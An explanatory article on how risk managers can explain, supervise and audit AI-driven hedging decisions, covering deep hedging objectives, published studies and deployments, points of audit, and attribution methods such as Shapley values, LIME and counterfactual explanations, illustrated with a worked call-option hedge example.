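# How human risk managers can explain, supervise and audit AI-driven hedging decisions

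## What is an AI-driven hedging decision, and when can a person audit it?

A hedge is a position that a bank or fund takes to offset losses on another position. For example, a fund that owns shares can sell futures on a share index. If the market falls, the fund loses money on the shares and makes money on the futures. Someone has to decide how large the offsetting position should be, which instrument to use and when to change it. For decades traders have worked this out with formulas, chiefly the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. More recently, researchers and a few banks have handed part of this work to trained models, mostly neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers ("weights") that a training program sets by repeated small corrections.

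A hedging decision is AI-driven when an AI model picks the size, instrument or timing of the hedge, even if a person then sends the order. Auditing the decision means establishing why the model picked that hedge, whether the choice was sound given the information available at the time, and who could have stopped it. How much of this a person can establish depends on the kind of model and when they examine the decision.

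### One option, two hedges

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price, the strike. A call is an option to buy, and its buyer pays a premium for it. Suppose a bank owns one call on a share index. The index and the strike are both at 100, and the call expires in 60 days. Interest and dividends are zero, so the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery at expiry) is also 100.

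The call's market price is 3.23, which implies a volatility of 20%. Volatility measures how widely the index's returns vary over a year, and implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula gives the option's market price.

Delta is the change in an option's price for a one-unit change in the price of the underlying index. The Black-Scholes hedge offsets that sensitivity by holding delta units of the index in the opposite direction. When the forward price equals the strike, the formula for a call's delta shrinks to

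delta = N(σ√T / 2)

where σ is the implied volatility, T the time to expiry in years and N the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.20 and T = 60/365, the term in brackets is 0.041 and delta is 0.516. The bank should therefore be short 0.516 units of the index, which means that it sells units it does not own and gains when the index falls.

For the same option, a trained model outputs a proposed sale of only 0.470 units. The hedge gap (the model's hedge ratio minus the benchmark's, both counted as units sold) is −0.046. A risk manager has to decide whether to accept the model's proposed hedge.

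The table gives the whole position's profit or loss by expiry if the bank sets up one of the two hedges, never adjusts it and pays no trading costs.

| Index at expiry | Short 0.516 units (Black-Scholes) | Short 0.470 units (model) |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| 100 | −3.23 | −3.23 |
| 106 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

Real desks keep adjusting their hedges, so the table covers only the first decision. The smaller hedge leaves the bank slightly exposed to the market's direction, so it does better than the benchmark if the index rises and worse if the index falls.

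At least four explanations fit the number 0.470, and a risk manager cannot tell from the number alone which one is right. The model may be saving on trading costs. It may have learned that implied volatility tends to rise when share indices fall, which cushions the call, so that a smaller short position is enough. Its training data may have drifted upwards, in which case the "hedge" is partly a bet on a rising market. Or the model may have received a stale index price. With the index at 99.07 instead of 100, the Black-Scholes formula itself gives 0.470. (A wrong volatility could not make the formula give 0.470, because the delta of a call never falls below one half when the forward is at the strike.) The risk manager would probably accept a saving on costs, would want to challenge a bet on the market, and would block an order based on a stale price.

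### How deep hedging arrives at a number

The Black-Scholes formula assumes an idealised market in which a trader can adjust the hedge continuously and at no cost while volatility stays constant. In that market, holding delta units of the underlying would reproduce the option's payoff exactly, and the trader would have nothing left to decide. Real desks pay a spread on every trade, run into position limits and move prices when they trade in size. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018) points out that traders therefore make their own adjustments to the formula's hedge.

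Their alternative drops the formula and starts from the outcome. For a bank that has sold an option, profit and loss at expiry is

premium − payoff + trading gains − trading costs

or, in symbols close to those of Buehler and colleagues,

PL = p₀ − Z + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − Σ cₖ(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)

Here p₀ is the premium received and Z is the payoff owed at expiry. Sₖ is the price of the hedging instrument on trading date k, and δₖ is the number of units held until the next date, negative for a short position. The function cₖ gives the cost of changing the holding, such as a fixed percentage of the value traded. In the running example, the bank bought the call, so it paid the premium and receives the payoff, and only the first two terms change sign.

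A policy is the function that maps the model's inputs to its trades. In deep hedging, the policy is a neural network, and training means finding the weights that minimize the risk in the profit and loss at expiry. A person has to choose how to define that risk. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a specified share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. With 10,000 simulated outcomes, the 5% CVaR is the average of the 500 largest losses.

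Buehler and colleagues wrote this in a form that a training program can handle. For a loss L and a worst share of 1 − α,

CVaR = the minimum over w of { w + E[max(L − w, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The program adjusts the extra number w together with the network's weights, and w ends up at the loss where the worst cases begin. Another option in the same paper is the entropic risk measure, (1/λ) log E[exp(−λ·PL)], where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of losses. Two banks with identical market data but different values of λ can get different hedges for the same call without either making a mistake. To judge whether 0.470 is right, a validator first has to know which risk measure it was chosen to minimise.

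Training then runs in a loop. A simulator generates a batch of price paths. On each trading date of each path, the network takes in the current information (prices, implied volatilities, perhaps trading signals or risk limits) and the existing position, and returns a new position. The program then computes the profit or loss on each path, applies the risk measure to the batch, and works backwards through the calculation to find how much each weight contributed to the risk. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the risk and starts again with new paths.

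Anyone checking a hedge needs to know what the bank already held, because the existing position is an input and the same option in the same market can get a different hedge depending on it. When the objective is CVaR, only the worst simulated paths affect the correction made to the policy in training. In a batch of 1,000 paths at the 5% level, that is 50 paths. The policy's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how the simulator generates extreme scenarios.

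Buehler and colleagues also proved that, for a given model of the market, a large enough network can represent a strategy arbitrarily close to the best possible one. The proof does not show that a particular training run has found such a strategy, or that the simulated market resembles the real one.

The objective can also reward speculation, because if the hedging instrument rises on average in the training paths, the model can lower its measured risk by betting on the rise. Buehler and colleagues gave an extreme example in which the market has a strong enough upward drift, the risk measure depends only on the average outcome, and the best position is unlimited. When they price an option, they therefore subtract the value of the best trading strategy with no option to hedge. An auditor can check for speculation by training the policy on the same paths with nothing to hedge, since any position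 it then takes is speculative.

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) addressed a related fault in *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*. Earlier work had shown that trained policies may adopt doubling strategies, which raise exposure after each loss to try to recover all the losses. François and colleagues added a penalty to the objective, proportional to the probability that the hedging portfolio's shortfall ever exceeds its starting value. They also trained a no-trade threshold alongside the network. If the proposed change in holdings, summed over all hedging instruments, is below the threshold, the program keeps the old position. The network's output and the executed hedge can therefore differ by design, and a reviewer who looks at only one may draw the wrong conclusion.

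Practitioners usually describe deep hedging as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its actions by using a reward instead of copying correct answers. Some specialists object to the label, and *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (Godin, 2026) sets out their case. They argue that the feedback comes only once, at the end of each path, and that, unlike most reinforcement learning, the method does not estimate how valuable each situation is (a value function) or try out actions at random to see what happens. They would call it, more modestly, a numerical method for a control problem.

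Godin agreed with the description but not the conclusion. He argued that standard textbooks define reinforcement learning by the problem being solved, and that they include methods that learn from whole episodes without a value function. The program doesn't need random exploration here because it can calculate directly how a different hedge would have turned out. This is possible either because the equations that drive prices are known and differentiable, or because training on historical data treats prices as unaffected by the hedger's decisions.

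The disagreement is about a word, but the facts behind it determine what an auditor can inspect. With the Black-Scholes formula, an auditor can use a pocket calculator to trace 0.516 back to a volatility, a strike and a date. A deep hedging model of the kind Godin described has no comparable derivation and no stored valuation of the alternatives, only a network that returns 0.470. The evidence for why it returns that number is in the simulator, the cost assumptions, the risk measure and the way the network's output changes when its inputs change. If the model was trained on historical prices, on the assumption that its hedges would not affect them, an auditor should also ask whether the bank is really too small to move the market. Buehler and colleagues showed how to build price impact into the simulator, but added that the effect of trading one instrument on the prices of the others remains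 the real difficulty.

### Models that choose between hedges

Unlike an option desk, many funds own a broad portfolio of shares and can choose among several kinds of protection, which differ in cost and in the market conditions they suit. In *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2020) trained a network to choose among four hedging strategies run by the French bank Société Générale, which employed two of the researchers. One reacts to small falls in share prices, one pays off in sudden crashes, one tends to gain when highly indebted companies lag the market, and one buys government bonds. The portfolio to protect was the MSCI World index of shares in 23 developed countries.

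The network takes two sets of inputs. The first is the strategies' past returns and volatilities, at lags from one day to three months. The second describes market conditions through an indicator of investors' appetite for risk, the correlation between bonds and shares, and credit spreads (the extra yield that companies pay over governments). The network outputs the percentage to put into each strategy and an overall leverage of up to three times. The new allocation takes effect one day after the observations, because asset managers need about a day to change their positions. Benhamou and colleagues trained the model on data from 2000 to 2006 and tested it on 2007, then trained it on 2000 to 2007 and tested it on 2008, and so on to June 2020.

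Over the last three years of the test, the hedged portfolio returned 22.45% a year, and its largest fall from a peak was 27%. The shares alone returned 10.27% a year, with a largest fall of 34%. A crude rule of buying, each year, whichever strategy had done worst the year before returned only 9.30%, but its largest fall was 15%, which makes it the better hedge if the aim is to avoid large losses.

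The reason is probably the reward, which in the best-performing version was net profit. The versions that maximised the Sortino ratio, which divides return by the volatility of losses, earned roughly a third as much over the whole test. A risk manager who inherits such a model should know that its makers tuned it to make money with hedging strategies rather than to minimise the worst losses.

The result is also fragile across the paper's sixteen versions. With the one-day delay, total performance ranged from 81.8% for the best version to −47.7% for the worst. Removing the market-condition inputs alone lowered the best version's performance to −29.5%, while removing the delay alone raised it to 193.8%, which nobody could have earned. The paper lists the bond-share correlation over one month, three months and a year as inputs, but its results refer to a six-month correlation. A validator who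 wanted to rebuild the model would have to ask which one it used.

In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) present a more recent model, which adjusts a position in a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of US shares. They built it for audit, with a small network and inputs that any trader would recognise, such as implied volatility and interest rates. Unlike the method that Godin defended, it has a value function and draws its actions at random during training, so a reviewer must also confirm that the randomness is switched off in the version in use, as it was in their tests.

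Even when a design can be audited, someone still has to check its reward and its data. Lucius and colleagues define the reward at each step as the gain on the index position minus trading costs. This leaves out the gain or loss on the option exposure that the position is supposed to protect. The program therefore learns when to be in or out of the market, and its test scores don't measure whether it also protects an option book. The paper also reports 18,018 trading days for a sample that runs from 2005 to 2023, but US markets opened on fewer than 4,800 days in that period.

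### Where such models are in use

Public evidence of live AI-driven hedging comes mainly from one bank, JP Morgan. *Deep hedging and the end of the Black-Scholes era*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the bank's analysts tried in 2008 to automate the hedging of one derivatives portfolio using conventional sensitivities such as delta. They soon gave up because the strategy needed constant manual adjustment for trading costs and other frictions. Some years later the bank tried again with machine learning. The manual adjustments had been a nuisance, but making them also meant that a person looked at the hedge.

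*JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging* reported that the bank was using machine learning to hedge part of its book of standard index options. Hans Buehler, then a senior manager there, said the main advantage was speed, since faster hedging let the bank quote larger volumes. The article's headline figure was a potential saving of up to 80% of hedging costs for some derivatives. *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* reported that in October 2021 the bank began testing the method, on its own internal books, for cliquets, which are options whose terms reset on a fixed schedule. A later report, *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets*, confirmed that the bank had gone live with the method for cliquets on the Euro Stoxx share index and that the S&P 500 was next. Buehler had left the bank by then. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0* reported that the bank's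 analysts were also developing a version that could hedge any book of options, instead of needing training for one book at a time.

These accounts are several years old and draw on what the bank's own managers said. They show that a large dealer used learned hedges in live trading for at least two kinds of product, but not how well the hedges performed or how much of the book such models hedge now.

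There is less evidence elsewhere. *RBC applies ‘deep hedging’ to stress scenarios* reported that RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, tested deep hedging for another purpose, to estimate what its trading desks would lose in the US Federal Reserve's annual stress test. Risk.net's topic page *Deep hedging* also lists a Citi model that forecasts how shocks change implied volatilities, but no live deployment at a fund. One author of the overlay study by Lucius and colleagues gives an email address at the asset manager BlackRock, but the study is a backtest, a trial on past prices, and is not evidence that BlackRock trades this way.

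Most evidence on the quality of learned hedges therefore comes from simulations and backtests. Buehler and colleagues tested theirs in a simulated market that followed the Heston model, a standard description of changing volatility. François and colleagues found that, with no trading costs, their learned hedge of S&P 500 options had about a sixth of the mean squared hedging error of delta hedging. They confirmed the advantage on historical data from 1996 to 2020, but they had set their simulator's parameters using data from the same years, so the test is weaker evidence of how the hedge would perform in different markets. In the study by Lucius and colleagues, the model had a positive risk-adjusted return from 2020 on, but its margin of error overlapped the result of holding the index, and they did not claim to have beaten it.

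*Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough* reported on a study in which deep hedging did 30% worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations. The study used "rough" volatility, which moves more jaggedly than volatility in older models. A policy's performance depends on the paths used to train it, so one would expect a result like this when the test market behaves differently from the training market.

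Official surveys measure AI use much more broadly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, covers AI of every kind and reports that three quarters of firms already used some, up from 58% in 2022. Finextra's news article *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 118 firms took part and that nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. A third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier, which contributes to the gap in understanding.

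The Bank and the Authority took answers for a new edition until 31 July 2026, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes AI as fast becoming a central part of the financial system worldwide. None of these headline figures measures AI-driven hedging, because a firm that uses AI only to sort customer emails counts as a user. The finding on partial understanding is still a warning for hedging, especially for a fund that buys its hedging model from a supplier and never sees the training data.

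### Four points of audit

A person can examine the sale of 0.470 units at four moments, and has different information and powers at each. Job titles vary between firms, but the work is divided roughly as follows.

| Point of audit | Who acts | Question about the example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the model | Validator | Does the policy hedge calls like this one sensibly in many kinds of market? | The model, its training and its permitted uses |
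| Check of an order | Trader, within limits that the risk manager set | Are the inputs current, and is the gap of −0.046 within the limit? | This order |
| Supervision during trading | Trader and risk manager | Is the gap growing, or appearing on every call in the book at once? | The orders that follow |
| Review afterwards | Internal auditor, with the validator | What did the model receive, propose and execute, and who intervened? | Procedures, and the model's approval |

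The trader runs the book and answers for its results. The risk manager works outside the trading desk, sets limits and can have positions cut. Validators test models that other people built, and they need enough skill and standing to get a model changed or refused. Internal auditors check whether everyone else, including the validators, followed the firm's rules. Supervisory guidance relies on this separation of roles.

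A validator has the most time and freedom to examine a hedging model when it is up for approval. She can run the policy through thousands of simulated markets, change one input at a time, and retrain it with different costs or another risk measure, but she can't see the actual day on which it will have to hedge. Opacity also first becomes a problem for the firm at this stage, because models that are hard to understand take longer to win approval for live trading, as Risk.net observed in *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*.

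When an order is about to leave, all the inputs are known, but there may be only a fraction of a second to look at them. Pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market, therefore do most of the checking. In the example, a control that compared the model's index price with a second source would catch the stale price of 99.07. It would let through a bet on a rising market, because every input to that order is correct.

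That kind of fault shows up across many orders. A gap of −0.046 on one call means little, but the same gap on a thousand calls leaves the bank long 46 units of the index. A trader who watches the whole book can see the exposure build up, and can lower the limits or return the book to the Black-Scholes hedge while someone finds the cause.

Once the outcome is known, it is easy to read too much into it. If the index ends at 106, the model's hedge has lost 0.05 and the benchmark 0.33, so the model's decision looks good. It would look just as good if the model had acted on the stale price. The internal auditor can tell the two cases apart only from the decision log, which stores the inputs, the model version, the proposed and executed trades, and any human action.

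It can also be unclear who is accountable for the decision. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of firms in the 2024 survey had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most named three or more accountable persons or bodies. Several people can review the 0.470 at different times, each for a good reason, without any of them being responsible for asking why it was not 0.516.

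## Can a trained model's choice of hedge be explained one decision at a time?

Suppose the risk manager wants to know why the model proposed selling 0.470 units of the index rather than 0.516. Reading the network's weights would not help her much. Even the small network that Lucius and colleagues built for audit has 65,536 weights between its two 256-unit layers alone. Most researchers therefore study how the network's output changes when its inputs change instead. Some methods assign each input a share of the hedge. Others find which changes to the inputs would have led the model to choose a different hedge. If the trader is a language model, the risk manager can also read the reasons it writes.

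### Dividing a hedge among its inputs

Feature attribution divides one output of a model among the inputs ("features") that produced it. The usual method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how the members of a team should share their joint earnings when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. Each member's share is the change in the total when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. To explain a hedge, the method treats the model's inputs as the members and the hedge as the total.

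An invented model has only two inputs, moneyness (the index price relative to the strike) and implied volatility. Across a reference set of past decisions, the model sells 0.50 units on average. If moneyness is fixed at today's value and volatility still varies as in the reference set, the average is 0.56. If volatility is fixed at today's value and moneyness varies instead, the average is 0.46. With both fixed at today's values, the model sells 0.47.

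| Order of joining | Change from moneyness | Change from volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Moneyness, then volatility | 0.56 − 0.50 = +0.06 | 0.47 − 0.56 = −0.09 |
| Volatility, then moneyness | 0.47 − 0.46 = +0.01 | 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +0.035 | −0.065 |

The two Shapley values sum to −0.03, the difference between today's hedge and the average hedge. For n inputs, the value of input i is

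φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(C) is the average hedge when only the inputs in C have today's values. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among its inputs that meets four conditions, which Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) set out in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*. The inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An input that never changes the output gets a share of zero, and two inputs that contribute equally get equal shares. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

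The attributions depend on the reference set, which someone has to choose. Suppose a colleague repeats the calculation using only last month's decisions, when the average hedge was 0.52. Filling in moneyness now gives 0.51, filling in volatility gives 0.49, and filling in both still gives 0.47. Moneyness receives −0.015 and volatility −0.035. The model, the market and the hedge are the same as before, but moneyness, which was a reason to sell more, is now a reason to sell less. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the model sold less than its long-run average, and the second explains why it sold less than last month's average.

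Neither calculation explains the hedge gap of −0.046, because neither compares the model's hedge with the Black-Scholes hedge. The risk manager can compare them by calculating attributions for both hedges from the same reference set and subtracting one set of attributions from the other. The differences show which inputs made today's gap larger or smaller than the average gap.

Even then, attribution can separate only some of the possible explanations for the 0.470 hedge. If the model is saving on trading costs, the existing position should receive a noticeable share of it, because such a model stays close to what the bank already holds. An upward drift in the training data cannot receive a share because it is not an input. A stale index price is an input, but the method treats it like any other price, so it divides up the hedge for an index at 99.07 without showing that the market was at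 100.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, because it needs an average hedge for every subset of them. That means 4 averages for two inputs, 32 for five and about 3 × 10²⁶ for 88. In practice people use SHAP, a family of approximations that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. A network cannot run with an input missing, so the program has to substitute another value, and this causes several of SHAP's problems.

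### Three policies for one swaption

*Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (Ahmadi and Godin, 2025) applies SHAP to learned hedges in the interest-rate market. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones, and a swaption is an option to enter a swap. In the paper's simulation, a bank has sold a swaption that lets the buyer enter a ten-year swap in five years' time and pay a fixed rate of about 2.5%. The bank loses money if interest rates rise far enough, and each month it adjusts a hedge made up of one, two or three other swaps.

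They trained policies for three measures of risk. The first was the mean squared hedging error, which counts surpluses and shortfalls equally. The second, downside risk, squares only the shortfalls. The third was CVaR for the worst 1% of cases. Every policy had the same five inputs: the level, slope and curvature of the yield curve (the interest rates for different maturities), the time left to expiry, and the current value of the hedging portfolio.

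The benchmark was rho-hedging, the interest-rate counterpart of delta hedging. It sets the swap positions so that a small change in the chosen features of the yield curve changes the value of the hedge and the swaption by the same amount. The table compares the policies that used two swaps with two rho-hedging benchmarks on 100,000 new simulated paths. Figures are losses per unit of the swaption's face value, so lower is better.

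| Hedge | Root mean squared error | Root downside risk | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on squared error | 0.0080 | 0.0042 | 0.0230 |
| Policy trained on downside risk | 0.0135 | 0.0022 | 0.0147 |
| Policy trained on CVaR | 0.0151 | 0.0030 | 0.0131 |
| Rho-hedge of level and slope, two swaps | 0.0120 | 0.0031 | 0.0175 |
| Rho-hedge of curvature, one swap | 0.0089 | 0.0039 | 0.0218 |

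Each policy beat the benchmarks on the measure it was trained for. But the policy trained on CVaR had a larger squared error than either benchmark in the table, and the policy trained on squared error had a worse CVaR than both. The advantage in squared error also drops from a third against the two-swap benchmark to a tenth against the simpler one-swap version. Ahmadi and Godin's conclusion that learned hedging "consistently outperforms" rho-hedging is therefore too strong.

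A third swap added little. Ahmadi and Godin also changed the simulated market after training. When they made rates return to their long-run averages a fifth faster, the CVaR policy's losses in the worst 1% of cases rose to 0.0156, compared with 0.0205 for the rho-hedge of level and slope. Losses were higher when they scaled the long-run averages by a fifth, at 0.0246 for the policy and 0.0290 for the rho-hedge. All of this evidence comes from simulations without trading costs, though the researchers say realistic costs made little difference.

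The researchers drew 3,000 decisions at random and applied SHAP to the positions in both swaps. To drop an input, they replaced it with random noise and ran the full network. The level of interest rates had a very large influence on all three policies. The value of the hedging portfolio was also very important to the policies trained on squared error and downside risk, but less so to the one trained on CVaR. For that policy the time left mattered more, probably because it becomes clearer near expiry whether a path will end among the worst 1%.

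A validator could use these results. Rho-hedging ignores past gains and losses, whereas two of the learned policies react strongly to them. The policy trained on downside risk could hold a larger position in the main swap when it was ahead, since its objective does not penalise a surplus. The SHAP values also agreed with an independent measure, the amount traded. They varied least for the CVaR policy, which traded less than half as much as the policy trained on squared error.

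However, a risk manager would want to know the policies' average positions, which the plots did not show. On average, the downside-risk policy held a long position in the second swap and the squared-error policy a short one, even though each input pushed the two policies in the same direction. Shapley values measure departures from a policy's average position and do not explain the average itself, so two policies can have similar SHAP plots while holding opposite positions.

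The most important finding about the policies' motives came from a different analysis. Ahmadi and Godin calculated how sensitive the bank's combined position remained to each feature of the yield curve. They found that early in the swaption's life the downside-risk policy took a large short exposure to curvature, which earns a premium on average in their simulator and so builds a buffer against later losses. The "hedge" was therefore partly a bet. A comparison of sensitivities revealed it, and it needed no feature attribution. (As with a no-trade threshold, the executed position could differ from the network's output, in this case because of exposure limits.)

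### Testing explanations where theory gives the answer

Ahmadi and Godin could judge the SHAP results only by whether they made financial sense. Brigo and colleagues wanted a firmer standard, so they chose the Heston model, in which five parameters describe how volatility changes. Banks have to infer these parameters from option prices, a task known as calibration. The researchers trained networks to calibrate the model from 88 implied volatilities, covering eight maturities and eleven strikes. They used 8,500 simulated examples for training and kept 1,500 for testing.

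In theory, the parameter for today's variance should depend mainly on short-dated options with strikes near the current price, and the parameter for long-run variance mainly on long-dated options. A sound explanation of a well-trained network should show the same pattern.

Brigo and colleagues tested LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which makes many random changes to the inputs of a single case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a linear one, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the smallest changes. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For the hedge of 0.470, they would show roughly how much the sale rises or falls with a small change in each input. Brigo and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which work backwards through the network's layers and compare its activity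 with its activity on a reference input.

The options that LIME ranked as most influential seemed randomly scattered across strikes and maturities, and the results could change between runs because the method depends on random numbers. Shapley values, averaged over the 1,500 test cases, matched the theory well for a standard fully connected network. For a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, they gave too much weight to long-dated options when the network estimated today's variance. That network's average error on this parameter was 6.47%, against 1.07% for the fully connected one. The Shapley values had pointed to a real fault, which is the study's best evidence that they are informative.

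The journal *Risk Sciences* published the study in February 2026. In the publisher KeAi's announcement, *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), Brigo says local methods "often produced unstable or financially unintuitive explanations" and contrasts them with Shapley values.

The study offers limited support for using Shapley values to explain a single hedge. Its Shapley results are averages over many cases, which can look sensible even if the individual attributions are noisy. The comparison with other methods was also uneven, because the researchers showed Shapley values separately for each of the five parameters but averaged the other methods over all five. Finally, the study contains no hedging decisions, because its network calibrates a pricing model.

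Validators could test an attribution method on a hedging policy trained in a simulated market with constant volatility and no trading costs, where the Black-Scholes hedge is close to correct. They could then compare the method's attributions for each decision with attributions calculated from the Black-Scholes formula. A method that fails this test should not be trusted in a market where the correct hedge is unknown.

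### From explaining positions to explaining results

Research on models that allocate money between assets has developed similarly. In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that divided a portfolio between cash and five shares. The model's 20 inputs were the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of each share. They found that Apple's closing price was the most important input.

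The researchers considered why Alibaba's opening price might increase the allocation to Apple. They imagined an investor who remembers that good news from Alibaba had lifted technology shares that day, and who finds the model's sensitivity to such links reassuring. But the researchers did not test whether the model had learned any such link, and an inventive reader can find an explanation for almost any attribution. With only a few years of prices and 20 closely related inputs, this attribution could just as well reflect a coincidence in the training data.

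Later papers used more meaningful inputs. In *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025), SHAP gave the most weight to a Treasury-bill spread and recent volatility, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned to distinguish calm markets from nervous ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) compared attributions with returns month by month, which made it possible to identify a month when a bet against the whole market caused a loss. *SAMP-HDRL* (2025) reports average SHAP values but also picks out the moments when they exceed a threshold. Picking out these moments would be valuable for hedging, because the most important decisions may fall on a few days in a crash and be hidden by an average.

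All of these papers explain what the model bought. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) point out that an input can have a large effect on positions and still lose money, for example if it causes so much trading that costs exceed gains. They therefore traced each input's effect from positions through to turnover, returns and the Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility). Their two models, one based on decision trees and the other a neural network, traded shares daily in a backtest from 2006 to 2024.

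Only about 10% of the attributions for the Sharpe ratio were statistically significant at the 5% level. If none of the inputs had any effect, about 5% would look significant by chance. Each attribution covered one input over a whole year, so an explanation of the profit on a single trade would probably be even noisier.

Liang and colleagues also provide the best evidence that such explanations are useful. They used past attributions to increase the influence of inputs that had helped and reduce the influence of those that had hurt, without retraining the models. For the neural network, the Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.575 to 0.825, while average daily turnover fell from 26.7% to 13.0%. Most of the improvement came from trading less, but the attributions must have contained real information to produce it. A hedging desk could do the same with hedging error in place of the Sharpe ratio,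 to learn which inputs reduce its losses as well as which ones change its positions.

### Where attributions mislead

Inputs to hedging models tend to be correlated. In the swaption simulator, shocks to the level of interest rates had a correlation of −0.63 with shocks to the slope and −0.41 with shocks to the curvature. A rise in rates also increases the value of the swaps the bank holds as a hedge. If a program replaces one of these inputs with unrelated noise, it can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a surge in rates with a large loss on the hedge. The network had little or no training on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless, but that output is still used to calculate the attributions.

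As Liang and colleagues note, Aas and colleagues had shown by 2021 that SHAP can mislead in this way and proposed filling in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) does something similar by averaging over situations that arise under the policy.

Accounting for correlation when filling in missing inputs avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to an input the policy doesn't use. Suppose a policy uses implied volatility but not past volatility, and the two are always equal. Filling in implied volatility changes the average hedge from 0.50 to 0.46. If the program fills in missing inputs independently, it attributes the whole −0.04 to implied volatility. If it accounts for the correlation, it attributes −0.02 to each input, because knowing either one is as good as knowing both.

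The right version depends on the purpose. Someone tracing a faulty data feed needs to know which inputs the program used, while someone who wants to know what market conditions the hedge reflects may prefer the version that accounts for correlations. A simpler remedy is to treat inputs that move together as a single input, though this makes the explanation less detailed.

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision because they measure different things. LIME estimates the effect of small changes around today's inputs, while SHAP values describe how today's output differs from the average over a reference set. If a policy has a no-trade threshold, like the one François and colleagues trained, and today's proposed trade is well below it, small changes in the market leave the position unchanged. LIME may then give every market input a coefficient of about zero, while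 SHAP may still give some of them large values. This disagreement is harmless if the reviewer understands both methods. But a reviewer who can choose between them after a loss can pick the more convenient explanation, so a firm should choose its method and reference set beforehand.

Random variation between runs is easier to deal with, because a reviewer can repeat the calculation many times and report the range of results. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes an explanation reproducible but no more accurate. Liang and colleagues found that performance attributions for the decision trees and the neural network were positively related, although the two models work very differently. This gives some reassurance that attributions reflect more than the quirks of one trained model.

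Decisions that depend on earlier trades are harder to explain one at a time. SHAP may correctly attribute most of today's hedge to the existing position without explaining why the bank held that position. That depends on yesterday's decision, which in turn depended on the position before it.

Beechey and Şimşek distinguish between explaining an action, its consequences, and a prediction of those consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the same distinction in detail. To explain consequences, the method hides some inputs from the policy for one decision only, lets it act normally afterwards, and measures how the expected result changes. In hedging, this would show how much today's volatility reading contributed to the final outcome, including its effect on later trades. Explaining a prediction is less natural for deep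 hedging, which has no value function, so someone would have to build one separately.

These calculations require so much computation that Beechey and Şimşek train additional models to approximate them, which gives the validator more models to check. The method also defines consequences as an average total reward, whereas many hedgers care about the worst cases, so a desk would have to adapt it to its own risk measure.

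A dishonest builder can also manipulate these explanations, so they cannot replace other tests. *X Hedging* (Aaslund, Berge and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem by replacing the neural network with decision trees instead of explaining it afterwards.

### The smallest change that would alter the hedge

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to act differently. *TREX* (2026) describes such methods as a way to show why a model chose one action over another. The usual approach is to search for the input x′ that is closest to the actual input x and produces a specified result. For instance, the reviewer might want the smallest change that would have made the model sell at least 0.50 units:

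minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.50

The risk manager has to specify a target because almost any change in the market alters a hedge slightly. She also needs a common scale for the inputs, since one point on the index and one point of volatility are not comparable. She could, for example, measure each change in units of that input's typical daily movement.

The search could help distinguish between some of the explanations for 0.470. Suppose the bank had no hedge when the model proposed selling 0.470 units, and the search shows that if the bank had already been short 0.50 units, the model would have left the position unchanged. One would expect this from a policy that is saving on trading costs, whereas a policy that simply preferred to be short 0.470 would have bought back 0.030 units.

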